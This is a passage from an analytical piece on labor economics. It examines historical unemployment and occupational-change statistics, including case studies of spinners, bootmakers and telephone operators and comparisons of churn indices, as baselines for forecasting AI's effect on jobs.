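The usual rate was the same in 1900 and 1954, but the nonfarm rate was more than a quarter lower in 1954. The two rates imply that nonfarm employees grew from about 57% of the labor force to about 79%. If 8.7% of nonfarm employees had still been unemployed in 1954, the usual rate would have been 6.9%. Unemployment was therefore lower in 1954 among the workers who could be laid off, even though the usual rate was unchanged. This supports the view that mechanization did not raise unemployment over those decades, but neither rate measures what happened to the families who had to leave farming.

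Lebergott's nonfarm rate also makes the old slumps look worse. Between 1907 and 1908, unemployment rose by 6.7 points as a share of the labor force and by 10.6 points as a share of nonfarm employees. The nonfarm rate somewhat overstates unemployment because it counts unemployed farm laborers but leaves farm workers out of the denominator. The overstatement was probably largest in 1900, when farming employed the most people, so the true improvement by 1954 was probably smaller than the table suggests.

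Occupational data collected by the Congressional Research Service only partly support the assumption that people in the countryside could always find work, which underlies the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's nonfarm chart. Farm owners and tenants made up 12.2% of gainful workers in 1930 but only 2.5% of the unemployed in 1937. Farm laborers made up 8.4% of gainful workers and 10.8% of the unemployed. So owners and tenants were rarely counted as unemployed, but laborers were counted more often than the average worker, at least during the Depression, when tractors and mechanical pickers were also displacing sharecroppers.

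The chart's nonfarm rate also covers more of the workforce as farming shrinks, from roughly half around 1870 to nearly all by 2015. An average over the whole period is therefore a poor baseline for an AI forecast. The chart's compiler also objects to summarizing the series with a single, unchanging measure of persistence.

### People who leave the labor force

When war production stopped in 1945, factory employment fell sharply, but unemployment rose only from 1.9% that year to 3.9% in 1946. Lebergott explained that other industries, which had been short of workers during the war, hired some of the people who had lost their jobs, and that the rest left the labor force. He thought such exits had become more common because more women worked. Women made up 18% of the labor force in 1900 and 31% in 1952, and in 1952 about 10 million women worked for part of the year and then withdrew.

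Among men, the importance of exits depends heavily on age. The Census Bureau adjusted its 1930 and 1940 figures to a common definition, and the Congressional Research Service reprints them. They imply the following changes between the two years, in percentage points of each group's population:

| Men aged | Fall in the share with a job | Rise in the share unemployed | Fall in the share in the labor force |
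|---|---|---|---|
| 14–19 | 13.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 20–24 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 0.4 |
| 25–44 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| 45–64 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 65 and over | 13.5 | 1.8 | 11.7 |

Almost all of the lost employment among men aged 25 to 44 shows up as unemployment, but very little of it does among men 65 and over. Employment fell the most among these older men, yet their unemployment rate in 1940 was 10.0%, the lowest of any group in the table.

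The Census Bureau warned against reading that rate as a sign of good opportunities, because men who lost a job after 65 tended to retire. Many had little choice, since some firms refused to hire anyone over 45 and mechanization was reducing demand for the skilled trades, where older men were concentrated. Other men would have retired in any economy, and census totals don't show how many men were in each group.

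Boys' employment fell partly because a 1938 federal law raised the minimum age for factory work to 16 and some places required children to stay in school longer. For an AI forecast, an 18-year-old who stayed in school because nobody was hiring had lost work, but a 15-year-old whom the law kept out of a factory had not. Over a longer period, the age limits in the statistics changed too. Counts of gainful workers began at age 10, while the official unemployment rate now begins at 16, so the end of child labor removed a group of workers from the data without making anyone unemployed.

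Retirement and schooling explain much less of the decline in work among men aged 25 to 54. About 97% of American men this age were in the labor force in the early 1950s, compared with about 89% in the early 2020s. If the additional eight percent outside the labor force had all been looking for work, the group's unemployment rate would have been roughly eight points higher. That is an upper limit on the undercount, because some of these men are ill, studying or looking after children.

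The household survey asks people whether they want a job, which can help separate chosen leisure from lost work. The official alternative measures, U-1 to U-6, use the answers. The broader ones add discouraged workers and people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work. According to *Measures of labor underutilization from the Current Population Survey*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced these measures in 1995 because the survey's redesign had changed the data behind an older set, so they can't provide a long baseline.

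For earlier years, the timing of exits from work is a rough guide to whether people left by choice. People who retire by choice have no particular reason to do it in a slump, so a burst of retirements during a slump probably includes many people who would otherwise have kept working.

### Shorter hours

Employers can also cut hours without dismissing anyone, and the hours lost this way in the 1930s did not raise the unemployment rate. In March 1932 the government asked 25,000 firms about their working hours, and in the manufacturing firms that replied, 63% of workers were on part time. Only about a quarter of the firms answered, so the true share is uncertain. Presidents Hoover and Roosevelt both encouraged employers to spread the available work over more people. Lebergott estimated that about 20% of factory workers were still on part time in November 1937.

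Other reductions in hours benefited workers. Lebergott estimated that vacations were ten times as common around 1950 as in 1900. A fall in total hours can therefore mean either that people are richer or that employers need them less.

Hours data have artifacts too. Reported hours per worker fell by about 7% in 1934, although the economy was recovering and hours normally rise early in a recovery. Darby pointed out that industry codes under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 limited the working week. Firms may have shortened hours to comply, but they may also have stopped counting rest and meal breaks as work time, or falsified their records to hide violations. Darby suspected that much of the fall was an artifact of reporting, but said it would take detailed historical research to settle the question.

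### Choosing an outcome for an AI forecast

Suppose a town has 100 people in its labor force, of whom 95 have jobs and five are unemployed. Six people then lose their jobs, and four of those six stop looking for work. The labor force is now 96 people, seven of them unemployed, so the unemployment rate rises from 5% to 7.3%. If all six had kept looking, it would have risen to 11%. In both cases the number of people with jobs falls from 95 to 89.

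The employment-to-population ratio is the share of adults who have a job. The table compares it with the unemployment rate and total hours for several changes in the same town:

| | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio | Total weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0% | 59.4% | 3,800 |
| Six lose their jobs and all keep looking | 11.0% | 55.6% | 3,560 |
| Six lose their jobs and four stop looking | 7.3% | 55.6% | 3,560 |
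| Six retire by choice and nobody replaces them | 5.3% | 55.6% | 3,560 |
| Nobody leaves, but the working week falls to 37.5 hours | 5.0% | 59.4% | 3,563 |

The town loses about the same amount of work in each of the four changes, but the resulting unemployment rate ranges from 5% to 11%. The employment-to-population ratio falls when people lose their jobs and give up looking for work, but it also falls when people retire voluntarily, and it doesn't change when the work week gets shorter. Total hours worked fall with every reduction in work, including those that people wanted.

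The measures can also differ on when a recovery is complete. The official table *Selected labor market indicators* shows that nonfarm jobs fell by 2.5% in the recession of 1948–49, and the hours worked in them by 3.8%. By 1950 hours were slightly above their 1948 level, but unemployment was still 5.3%, compared with 3.8% in 1948, and the employment-to-population ratio was half a percentage point lower.

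The best single outcome for forecasting how much work AI will remove is the employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54. It includes people who stop looking for work, and the age limits exclude most students and retirees. Forecasts should also include total hours per adult in the same age group, since employers may shorten the working week instead of cutting jobs. Both measures need a baseline from the survey years, because annual employment figures before 1940 contain the errors that Romer found. The unemployment rate is a narrower measure that counts only people who are looking for work without finding it. People in their early twenties need a separate figure that excludes full-time students, since the 25–54 ratio would miss a graduate who never gets a first job.

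## What happened to workers whose jobs were mechanized

National totals don't show what happened to displaced workers, so researchers have studied particular occupations before and after mechanization. They now have such evidence for British hand spinners, English bootmakers and American telephone operators. With it, they can separate incumbents, who already had the jobs, from later entrants, who would otherwise have taken them later, while the totals combine the two groups.

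### What counts as technological unemployment

Economists have used the term "technological unemployment" for about a century without agreeing on what it means. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, read all 153 articles that mention it in twelve leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, while others mean joblessness among workers whose skills a machine has made redundant. They also differ on whether the unemployment has to be permanent.

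Suppose a new loom puts 10,000 weavers out of work for three years and the national unemployment rate doesn't change. One economist could call this technological unemployment, while another could cite it as evidence that none occurred.

Küsters and Schneider propose a general definition of technological unemployment: workers lose their jobs because employers adopt a different technology or method, and they are not immediately re-employed. Researchers should then state its scale and duration. "Occupational" technological unemployment affects workers in one occupation, while "aggregate" unemployment of this kind raises the overall rate. "Permanent aggregate" means total demand for labor falls and does not recover. People who stop working because they have become richer don't count, since they aren't looking for a job.

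None of these definitions covers people who enter the labor market after mechanization. A girl who turns 16 after the machines arrive has not lost a job, but the job she would have taken may no longer exist. Entrants like her could end up better or worse off than the incumbents, so assessing the effect on them requires separate evidence.

### The hand spinners

The largest known case took place before Britain had any employment statistics. In the 18th century, women across the country spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home. Spinning machines spread from about 1770, first for cotton and later for wool and flax, and output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarizes a 2026 study of the results, published in the history journal *Past & Present*.

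Britain held no census until 1801, so the number of spinners in 1770 is also a reconstruction. The historian Craig Muldrew had suggested that perhaps 10% of England's population worked in spinning. Schneider's estimate for Britain as a whole is 8%, or about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women, with some children. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), gave a figure of up to 20% of women and children. None of these percentages is comparable with an unemployment rate, which is a share of the labor force. If half the population worked, 8% of the population would be 16% of workers, though many women spun for only part of the year.

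Schneider then estimated how many of these jobs the factories had replaced. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. One reason was the spinning mule, a machine introduced in 1780. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) finds that it moved spinning from women to men, mainly because of the strength it required. Women and children had therefore lost work equal to about 7.5% of the population. This is an upper limit on unemployment, because some of them found work outside the textile factories.

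To find out how many did not, Schneider collected more than 200 written sources on the work available to women. Three of them cover many places:

| Source | Places covered | Work for women |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Young, a writer on farming, about 1770 | Places on three tours of England | Widely available; spinning in more than half of the places |
| Frederick Eden, a social commentator, 1797 | Fewer places than Young | Little or seasonal work in only a handful |
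| Poor Law Commission, a government inquiry into poor relief, 1834 | 1,563 parishes that replied | None in 14%; little or irregular work in 34%; seasonal work in 19% |

The last two groups of parishes in the 1834 survey partly overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

Parishes that replied in 1834 may differ from the places Young visited, so Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, women spun in more than 40% of these places, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By 1834, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20% reported seasonal work.

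An unemployment series would have missed much of this even if someone had compiled one. Most women combined spinning with harvest work and other jobs, and relied on spinning most when farms weren't hiring. After spinning disappeared, a woman might still have work in August but none in January. An August survey would have counted her as employed, and a January survey would have counted her as outside the labor force if she had stopped looking. The Board of Trade's later method, which relied on trade unions' reports, would not have counted her at all.

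### What the parish evidence can't prove

Parishes reported whether women could find work, not how many were unemployed or why. Several mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which is the most direct evidence about the cause. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) quotes similar testimony from the writer William Cobbett, who in the 1820s blamed blanket-making machinery for the misery of a Gloucestershire village where women had once spun for Witney. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute Allen's view that spinners' high wages led to the invention of the machines, but Allen agrees that the machines caused large-scale unemployment.

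Other changes reduced women's work during those sixty years. Landowners enclosed common land, turning it into private farms. *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850* describes how women lost grazing, garden plots and firewood, and had to look for paid farm work, which was scarce in many areas. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, attributes the loss of women's usual work around 1795 to a shortage of wool as well as the decline of spinning.

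The timing of the decline doesn't settle its cause. In 1797, more than two decades after the first cotton-spinning machines, Eden found few places without work. Most of the recorded decline therefore came later, which is consistent with the later mechanization of wool and flax. But that period also included further enclosure and the farming slump after 1815.

The matched places also suggest that the loss of spinning was not the only cause of the shortage of work. Half of them had little or irregular work in 1834, but Young had recorded spinning in fewer than half, so some places that were short of work had no recorded spinning. Young may have overlooked spinning in some of those places. A stronger test would compare parishes that lost spinning with similar parishes that never had it.

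The 1834 survey is also mainly evidence about later generations, since a woman who was 20 when Young made his tours would have been over 80 by then. It shows that many places had not replaced the work after two generations, but not what happened to the women who stopped spinning.

### Handloom weavers, whose pay fell first

The spinning machines also created a boom in weaving, because someone had to weave all the cheap yarn. By 1810–20 Britain had nearly a quarter of a million handloom weavers. Allen estimates that at their peak they earned two or three times as much as laborers. He argues that these high earnings led to the weavers' replacement by making even a poor machine worth using.

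The first commercially successful power loom moved its shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But factory owners could run it for longer hours, hire women at lower pay and use a new machine to prepare the yarn. In Allen's cost model of a 100-loom mill at 1800–14 prices, a loom averaging 38 crossings a minute would have earned a 15% return. If hand weavers had earned only a building laborer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to pay, a speed manufacturers did not reach until 1822.

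Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their employment fell soon afterward. An unemployment rate would not have shown the wage collapse, because the weavers still had work. By mid-century, building laborers earned three or four times as much as weavers. Someone looking at the weaving trade in 1810 would have concluded that spinning machines created well-paid jobs, but those jobs stayed well paid for only about a generation.

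Allen calculated his earnings figures partly by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of cloth, then multiplying the difference by the number of pieces woven in a week. Errors in these prices would affect the result, but contemporary reports of weavers' weekly pay show the same rise and collapse.

### The bootmakers

English bootmaking mechanized later, when the census could record it. In the late 1850s, manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers who used it could make more than four times as much as hand workers. Yet according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851 and still had about 213,000 in 1911.

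The economic historian Hillary Vipond used over 170 million individual records to break that total down by the task each bootmaker did. British census data usually sort people into about 800 occupational categories, but *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (Vipond, 2022) explains that the original descriptions contain about 15,000 more specific ones. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), reports that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the craft jobs declined because young men stopped entering the trade.

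This differs from Vipond's own preliminary estimates. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020) estimated that about 30,000 women had experienced technological unemployment and 110,000 men had been displaced. The total is close to the later count of lost craft jobs, but that count measures jobs that disappeared between censuses, not people who lost their jobs.

If people work from age 15 to 65 and a trade has equal numbers at every age, a fifth of its workers reach 65 each decade. With no new entrants, the trade would shrink by 20% of its original size every ten years without any dismissals. Retirement alone could therefore account for the decline in bootmaking, which lost roughly two-thirds of its craft jobs in six decades, or about 11% of the original number per decade.

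The decline was faster than average among binders, who were mostly women and sewed the upper parts of boots by hand. Their numbers fell steeply after 1858, and nearly every county eventually lost 90% of them. Women could work as sewing machinists instead, but most of those jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so many binders would have had to move. We can't infer how these women fared from the finding about young men.

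Later entrants had to adjust too. The same two counties gained nearly half of the new jobs, while almost every part of England lost craft jobs. The population also roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so although the number of bootmaking jobs stayed the same, a much smaller share of young people worked in them. Vipond told Platypus Economics that older workers had been able to stay in their trade because the change was slow, and that a much faster AI transition might not allow this.

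### The telephone operators

Telephone operators had much less time to adjust. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard until telephone companies installed machines that let callers dial numbers themselves. The physical changeover took a few minutes, and in smaller cities it usually covered every subscriber at once.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used company records and local newspapers to date the change in each city. It concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Similar cities often switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Lowell's experience in the years between gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the machines.

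National totals hid the early job losses. The telephone industry went from 135,000 operators in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even though 32% of the telephones in the main network had dials by then. The network was growing fast enough to need more operators elsewhere. The total did not fall until the 1930s, and by 1940 it was 153,000.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied later entrants by comparing women aged 16 to 25 in successive censuses, before and after their city switched. The number working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Operators made up only about 2% of employment in this group, but many women did the job for just a few years, so the change may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15% of the generations most affected.

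The share of young women who worked did not fall. More of them became secretaries or typists, or took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for the available workers. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign of lower wages, though wage data for the period are limited. The adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had reduced demand.

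Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with operators in cities that had not switched and with other working women from the same neighborhood who were similar in age, family background and marital status. Operators whose cities had switched were less likely to still be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. The average effect was smaller because many women stopped working as they got older anyway, but losing the job hurt those who would have made a career of it.

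The finding about later entrants depends on how Feigenbaum and Gross define working. They include everyone the census places in the labor force with an occupation, so an unemployed typist can count as working. The result is good evidence that young women did not withdraw from the labor force, but weaker evidence that they all found jobs.

Other studies that follow people between censuses also find losses among workers already in the affected jobs. *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson and Poignant, 2023) found that displaced Swedish ironworkers moved within the country more often than those who were not displaced, and ended up in occupations that paid about 10% less. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) found that in the late 19th-century United States, older workers were more likely to switch to unskilled physical labor, while younger workers led the move into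 growing occupations.

### Errors in following people between censuses

These studies avoid the problems of national totals but have others. To follow someone, researchers usually search the next census for a person with the same name, birthplace and approximate year of birth. Sometimes they find the wrong person, who probably has a different occupation, so the error looks like a career change.

Suppose that half of the workers in mechanized cities leave their trade within ten years, compared with 30% elsewhere. If 15% of the matches are false, and 98% of the wrongly matched people work in other trades, the results are:

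| | True share leaving the trade | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanized cities | 50% | 57% |
| Other cities | 30% | 40% |
| Difference | 20 points | 17 points |

False matches make it look as if more people changed occupation, so a study that reports only how many workers left a mechanized trade will exaggerate the disruption. If a study instead compares those workers with similar workers, false matches will make the machine's effect look smaller than it was.

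Women are harder to follow because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross illustrate this with a character from *The Great Gatsby*. Daisy Fay, born in Kentucky in 1902, is an operator in 1920 and marries Tom Buchanan in 1922. A search for Daisy Fay in the 1930 census will miss her and may find another Daisy from Kentucky who married a man named Fay. Most studies of this period therefore follow only men. Limiting a study to women whose marital status didn't change would exclude the typical operator, who was young and single. It could also bias the results, since losing a job may affect whether and when someone marries.

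Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. They found about 35% of the 1920 operators there, and about half of those had a 1930 census record. That left 16,253 of the original 96,183 women, or 17%. Most users create pages for their own ancestors, so the sample probably underrepresents women who never had children, who may have been the most likely to make a career of the job.

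To correct for this, Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to match, based on characteristics recorded in the first census, such as age, marital status and children. These weights can't fully account for later events, such as having children. But women in cities that switched were no more or less likely to be matched than women elsewhere, and the results were similar for women whose marital status had not changed. The matching is therefore unlikely to explain the losses among incumbents, though the losses could be larger or smaller among the women who were never found.

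Linked censuses can reveal lasting damage, but because they are ten years apart, they also miss most temporary unemployment and can't show how long it lasted. An operator who lost her job in 1921, spent four years without work and then found a similar job would look in 1930 as if nothing had happened. One who lost her job in early 1930 would be counted only weeks or months later, and might be listed as an operator because the 1930 census still recorded people by their usual occupation.

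The choice of which occupations to study creates a bias that better matching can't fix. Schneider, in *Stranded spinsters*, notes that familiar examples such as handloom weavers and telephone operators have overshadowed the hand spinners, who mostly worked at home. Dramatic cases and cases with good records attract attention. Bootmaking suited Vipond's study because it mechanized while Britain was taking regular censuses. Schneider considers hand spinning atypical too, because it employed so many people and the machines were so much more productive. Averaging these cases would not show what usually happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose occupations without knowing how their workers fared, for example by studying every occupation above a certain size.

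### Which claims the cases contradict

Many of the telephone operators and Swedish ironworkers were still worse off years after their jobs were mechanized, which contradicts the claim that displaced workers generally find equally good jobs. The bootmakers' case is not evidence for the claim, since few of them had to look for new work.

The mechanization of hand spinning is strong evidence against the claim that technology has never caused lasting joblessness. Its effects began in the 1780s and continued until at least the mid-1830s, much longer than an ordinary business cycle. Loss of work among women was widespread by 1834, although Mokyr and colleagues doubt that technological unemployment was widespread in the British Industrial Revolution. Enclosure and the farming slump may have caused part of this loss, and it is uncertain how much the machines caused.

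None of these cases contradicts the narrower claim, made in *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, that technology has not permanently reduced total demand for labor. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) accept that more jobs have appeared than disappeared over the past two centuries. Studies of single occupations can't confirm or refute this because they don't measure employment across the whole economy.

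The cases also differ in whether the next generation adapted. Young American women kept working after their cities switched to dial telephones, but many English parishes had little work for women two generations after the first spinning machines. Spinning had been a much larger source of employment than telephone operation, and men took most of the new factory jobs. Schneider thinks this was probably an important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

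## Comparing occupational change across a century

Studies of individual occupations, such as spinners, bootmakers and telephone operators, can't show whether jobs in general are changing faster or slower than they used to. People who expect AI's effects to be mild often argue that today's changes are small by past standards. Testing that claim requires a measure that covers every occupation, but the census has changed its occupational categories many times.

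### The dissimilarity index

The usual measure is the dissimilarity index. To calculate it, economists work out each occupation's share of employment at two dates, add up the changes without regard to sign, and halve the total:

D = ½ × sum of |later share − earlier share|

Researchers can measure occupational change by adding up the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. They halve the total because every percentage point that one occupation loses is a point that others gain. The result is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

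Suppose three groups have 50, 30 and 20% of all jobs, and later have 48, 31 and 21%. The changes are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the index is 2 points. Now suppose statisticians introduce a new code that takes 5 points from the second group, although nobody has changed work:

| | Earlier share | Later share, old codes | Later share, new code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 48 | 48 |
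| Second group | 30 | 31 | 26 |
| Third group | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| New code | none | none | 5 |
| Index | | 2 | 6 |

The changes are now 2, 4, 1 and 5, so the index is 6 points, and two-thirds of it is an artifact. Putting the new code's workers back in the second group would remove the error, but in real data a new code often draws workers from several old groups.

### The record since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, measured US occupational change from 1880 onward. They used the census up to 2000 (except 1890, for which they had no data) and then the annual American Community Survey. They sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad occupational groups and added up the absolute changes in the groups' shares of employment over each decade. They call the total "churn" and do not halve it, so it is twice the dissimilarity index. Between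 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which added 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.4.

The most turbulent period was 1940–1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railroads. Professional and office jobs grew rapidly. The 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest decades since 1880, and the 2000s were not much more turbulent.

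The result changes if the last period extends past 2019. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was greater than in any decade since the 1970s, and it was slightly greater still between 2010 and 2024, according to the Current Population Survey. David Deming told the Harvard Gazette that the researchers had expected to find little change (*Is AI already shaking up labor market?*, 2025).

Part of this acceleration comes from the length of the periods. If the occupational mix shifts steadily in one direction, 12 years will show a third more churn than nine years, and 14 years over 50% more. Deming and colleagues compare these longer periods with ordinary decades without adjusting for length. But some of the acceleration also appears over equal periods. Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5% of employment from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7% over the next ten years.

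Generative AI can't have started these trends, because they began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Growth in low-paid service jobs stalled in the early 2010s, and science and technology jobs rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Deming and colleagues link the retail decline to online stores, which adopted an earlier kind of AI to predict what customers would buy. They link the stall in service jobs mainly to rising wages, and leave open whether the rapid change since the pandemic will last.

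### ITIF's measure

ITIF reached a similar conclusion about the long run in its 2017 study, which starts in 1850 and uses detailed occupations. The study compares each occupation's growth with the growth of all employment. If employment grows by 10% and an occupation grows by 4%, ITIF counts a relative loss of 6% of that occupation's jobs. It adds up all the relative gains and losses and divides by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. In terms of the dissimilarity index, this gives:

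ITIF churn = 2 × D × (jobs at the end ÷ jobs at the start)

The last factor makes periods of fast job growth look more turbulent. ITIF says the labor force grew by more than 40% per decade in the 19th century, so its 60% churn figure for the 1850s corresponds to at most 43% on Deming and colleagues' measure. The two measures differ much less in recent decades, when employment grew slowly.

Another weakness of the early peak is that the censuses of 1850 and 1860 recorded occupations only for free people, so freed farm workers first entered the data in 1870. ITIF found that the number of farm laborers rose by 186% in the 1860s after allowing for overall job growth, and it attributes part of the shift within farming to emancipation. But many of the freed workers had already been doing farm work, and only their legal status and their inclusion in the occupation data had changed.

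ITIF also calculated a stricter version that counts a decline only when an occupation loses jobs outright. This halves the figure for the 1850s to 30%. The two versions rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.90 or more. ITIF takes this as a sign that either captures the historical pattern. But both use the same coded data, so an error in the codes would affect both, and the correlation would not reveal it.

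In its 2025 article, ITIF again said that occupational churn was declining, but it charted a different statistic, quarterly job losses at workplaces that shrink or close, as a share of employment. A firm that replaces ten typists with ten programmers loses no jobs on this measure, although its occupations have changed. If a restaurant closes and another opens next door, the measure counts job losses even though the occupational mix stays the same. The chart is evidence about job security and has little bearing on whether occupations are changing more slowly.

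### Translating old codes into new ones

To compare censuses, researchers use a crosswalk, a table that assigns each old occupation code to a code on a common list. ITIF used two sets of census data that the University of Minnesota had already converted, one to the occupations of 1950 and the other to those of 2010. The second set begins in 1950. The choice of list changes the results:

| ITIF churn | 1950 list | 2010 list |
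|---|---|---|
| Highest decade | 60%, 1850s | 46%, 1960s |
| 2000–2010 | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

A 1950 list of occupations has no separate headings for most computer jobs, so people who move into them can be counted under an older heading. This tends to understate occupational change in recent decades. The last row also covers only five years. At the same pace, churn measured with the 2010 list would reach 20% over a full decade, slightly more than in the 2000s. ITIF's claim that churn had fallen to a historic low in the early 2010s therefore depends partly on comparing a five-year period with full decades.

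Some occupations disappear from the data and later reappear. The converted data list 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. ITIF filled the gap with the midpoint, about 4,750, using the same straight-line interpolation that Lebergott used for the labor force. The count of decorators and window dressers rose for at least 70 years and then dropped to zero in 1970. ITIF set the 1960 figure to zero as well, which removed the false collapse along with any real change in the 1960s.

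Recoding may also explain part of the 1960s peak on the 2010 list. ITIF reports that material moving workers fell by 1.5 million in that decade, office clerks by 1.8 million and "other production workers" by 1.9 million. Yet it also names freight, stock and material movers, along with secretaries, among the decade's fastest-growing occupations. Employment in such similar work is unlikely to have fallen sharply under one heading while growing quickly under another, so the census or the crosswalk probably moved some workers between headings.

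The US had about 66 million jobs in 1960, so the three declines together equal about 8% of employment. If recoding caused all of them, it would account for about a third of the decade's churn, because each recoded job counts once as a loss and once as a gain. It would also weaken ITIF's claim about where the decade's new jobs came from, since some of the new freight movers and secretaries would be existing workers with new codes.

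Deming and colleagues reduced this problem by using broad groups. In today's standard classification, freight movers and other material movers belong to the same group, so recoding between them does not affect churn. Their finding that 1940–1970 was the most turbulent period is therefore good evidence that the post-war peak was real, but not that it reached ITIF's 46%.

They still had to join three crosswalks (1880–1950, 1950–2000 and 2000–2022) using their overlapping years. A difference between decades in separate crosswalks could be an artifact of the mapping. But the turbulent 1950s and 1960s and the calm 1990s all fall within the 1950–2000 crosswalk, so the contrast between them doesn't depend on a join.

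Crosswalks cannot correct for changes in the job titles employers use. The US had four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and Deming and colleagues think part of the growth probably came from employers giving existing workers, such as office supervisors, new titles.

### Broad groups and the decline of farming

Broad groups hide real changes too. When young women became secretaries instead of telephone operators, they stayed within what is now the office and administrative group, so a 20-group index would miss the change. Merging occupations can lower the index or leave it the same, but never raise it. Detailed occupations capture more of what workers experience, but recoding can distort them more easily. An index based on 20 groups therefore can't serve as a baseline for one based on several hundred occupations.

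Farming accounted for a third of all churn in the first decade of the 20th century but less than 3% since the 1970s, according to ITIF. By 1970 only about 3% of workers were still in farming, so the sector could no longer contribute much. Part of the long decline in churn therefore reflects the move out of farming coming to an end, which is weak evidence of how quickly other jobs come and go.

Excluding farming would give a better baseline for forecasts about office work, since so few of today's workers are farmers. It would also leave out farm relatives who were counted as employed although they had too little to do. But it would remove the most disruptive change in the record. Deming and colleagues point out that leaving agriculture usually meant moving to a city, a disruption that churn does not measure. A careful comparison would give the index both with and without farming.

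Even without farming, there is no sign that occupational change was slow in the post-war decades. ITIF counts 885,000 more janitors, 700,000 more nursing aides and 600,000 more secondary-school teachers in the 1960s, increases that reflected new offices, more health care and the baby boom. The index combines such changes in demand with the effects of technology. High churn in the past is therefore evidence that the economy can absorb a large change in occupations, but not that it absorbed equally large numbers of workers displaced by machines.

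### Short gaps and small samples

The amount of occupational change measured also depends on the time between observations. If an occupation's share rises from 50% to 52% in one year and returns to 50% the next, adding up the sizes of the yearly changes gives four percentage points, while comparing the first year with the last gives zero. Ten-year comparisons miss such reversals, and yearly ones include temporary effects of recessions and the pandemic.

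Missing censuses cause a related problem, because change over twenty years gets compared with change over ten. Deming and colleagues found more churn in 1880–1900 than in any decade of the computer era, but they acknowledge that the earlier period covers twenty years. ITIF puts churn in that period at 22%, using the 1950 list of occupations, compared with around 20% for the 1980s. If the 22% is a total for both decades, the average pace was probably slower than in the 1980s.

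Yearly and monthly comparisons have to rely on surveys, which add sampling noise. Even if no occupation's true share changes, two samples will give slightly different estimates. In most statistics, errors above and below the truth tend to cancel out, but the index ignores the sign of each change, so the errors add up. For an occupation with share p and two separate random samples of n workers, the standard error of the estimated change is:

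√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Sampling error can make an occupation's share of employment appear to change between two surveys when it hasn't. The average false change, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times the standard error of the change in share. An index of occupational change that takes half the sum of these absolute changes will therefore be above zero even if nothing has happened. With 50,000 workers in each sample, it would show about 1.1 points of false change across 20 equally large groups and about 5 points across 400 equally large occupations. Using many small occupations therefore makes a short-run survey index look more turbulent, especially compared with one based on a census, which covers far more workers.

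Deming and colleagues reduced the noise in the Current Population Survey by averaging a year of monthly surveys, but noise remains a problem for narrow groups. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the survey is much smaller than the private payroll data some researchers use, which limits what it can show about workers of a particular age and level of AI exposure. Large government files of wage records can't replace the survey because they identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

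### Change inside an occupation

The index does not measure changes in the work people do within an occupation. Lawrence Summers gave the Harvard Gazette the example of keyboards, which only a few people once used and nearly everyone now uses. The index includes the decline of typists but not the lawyers and managers who began to type their own letters.

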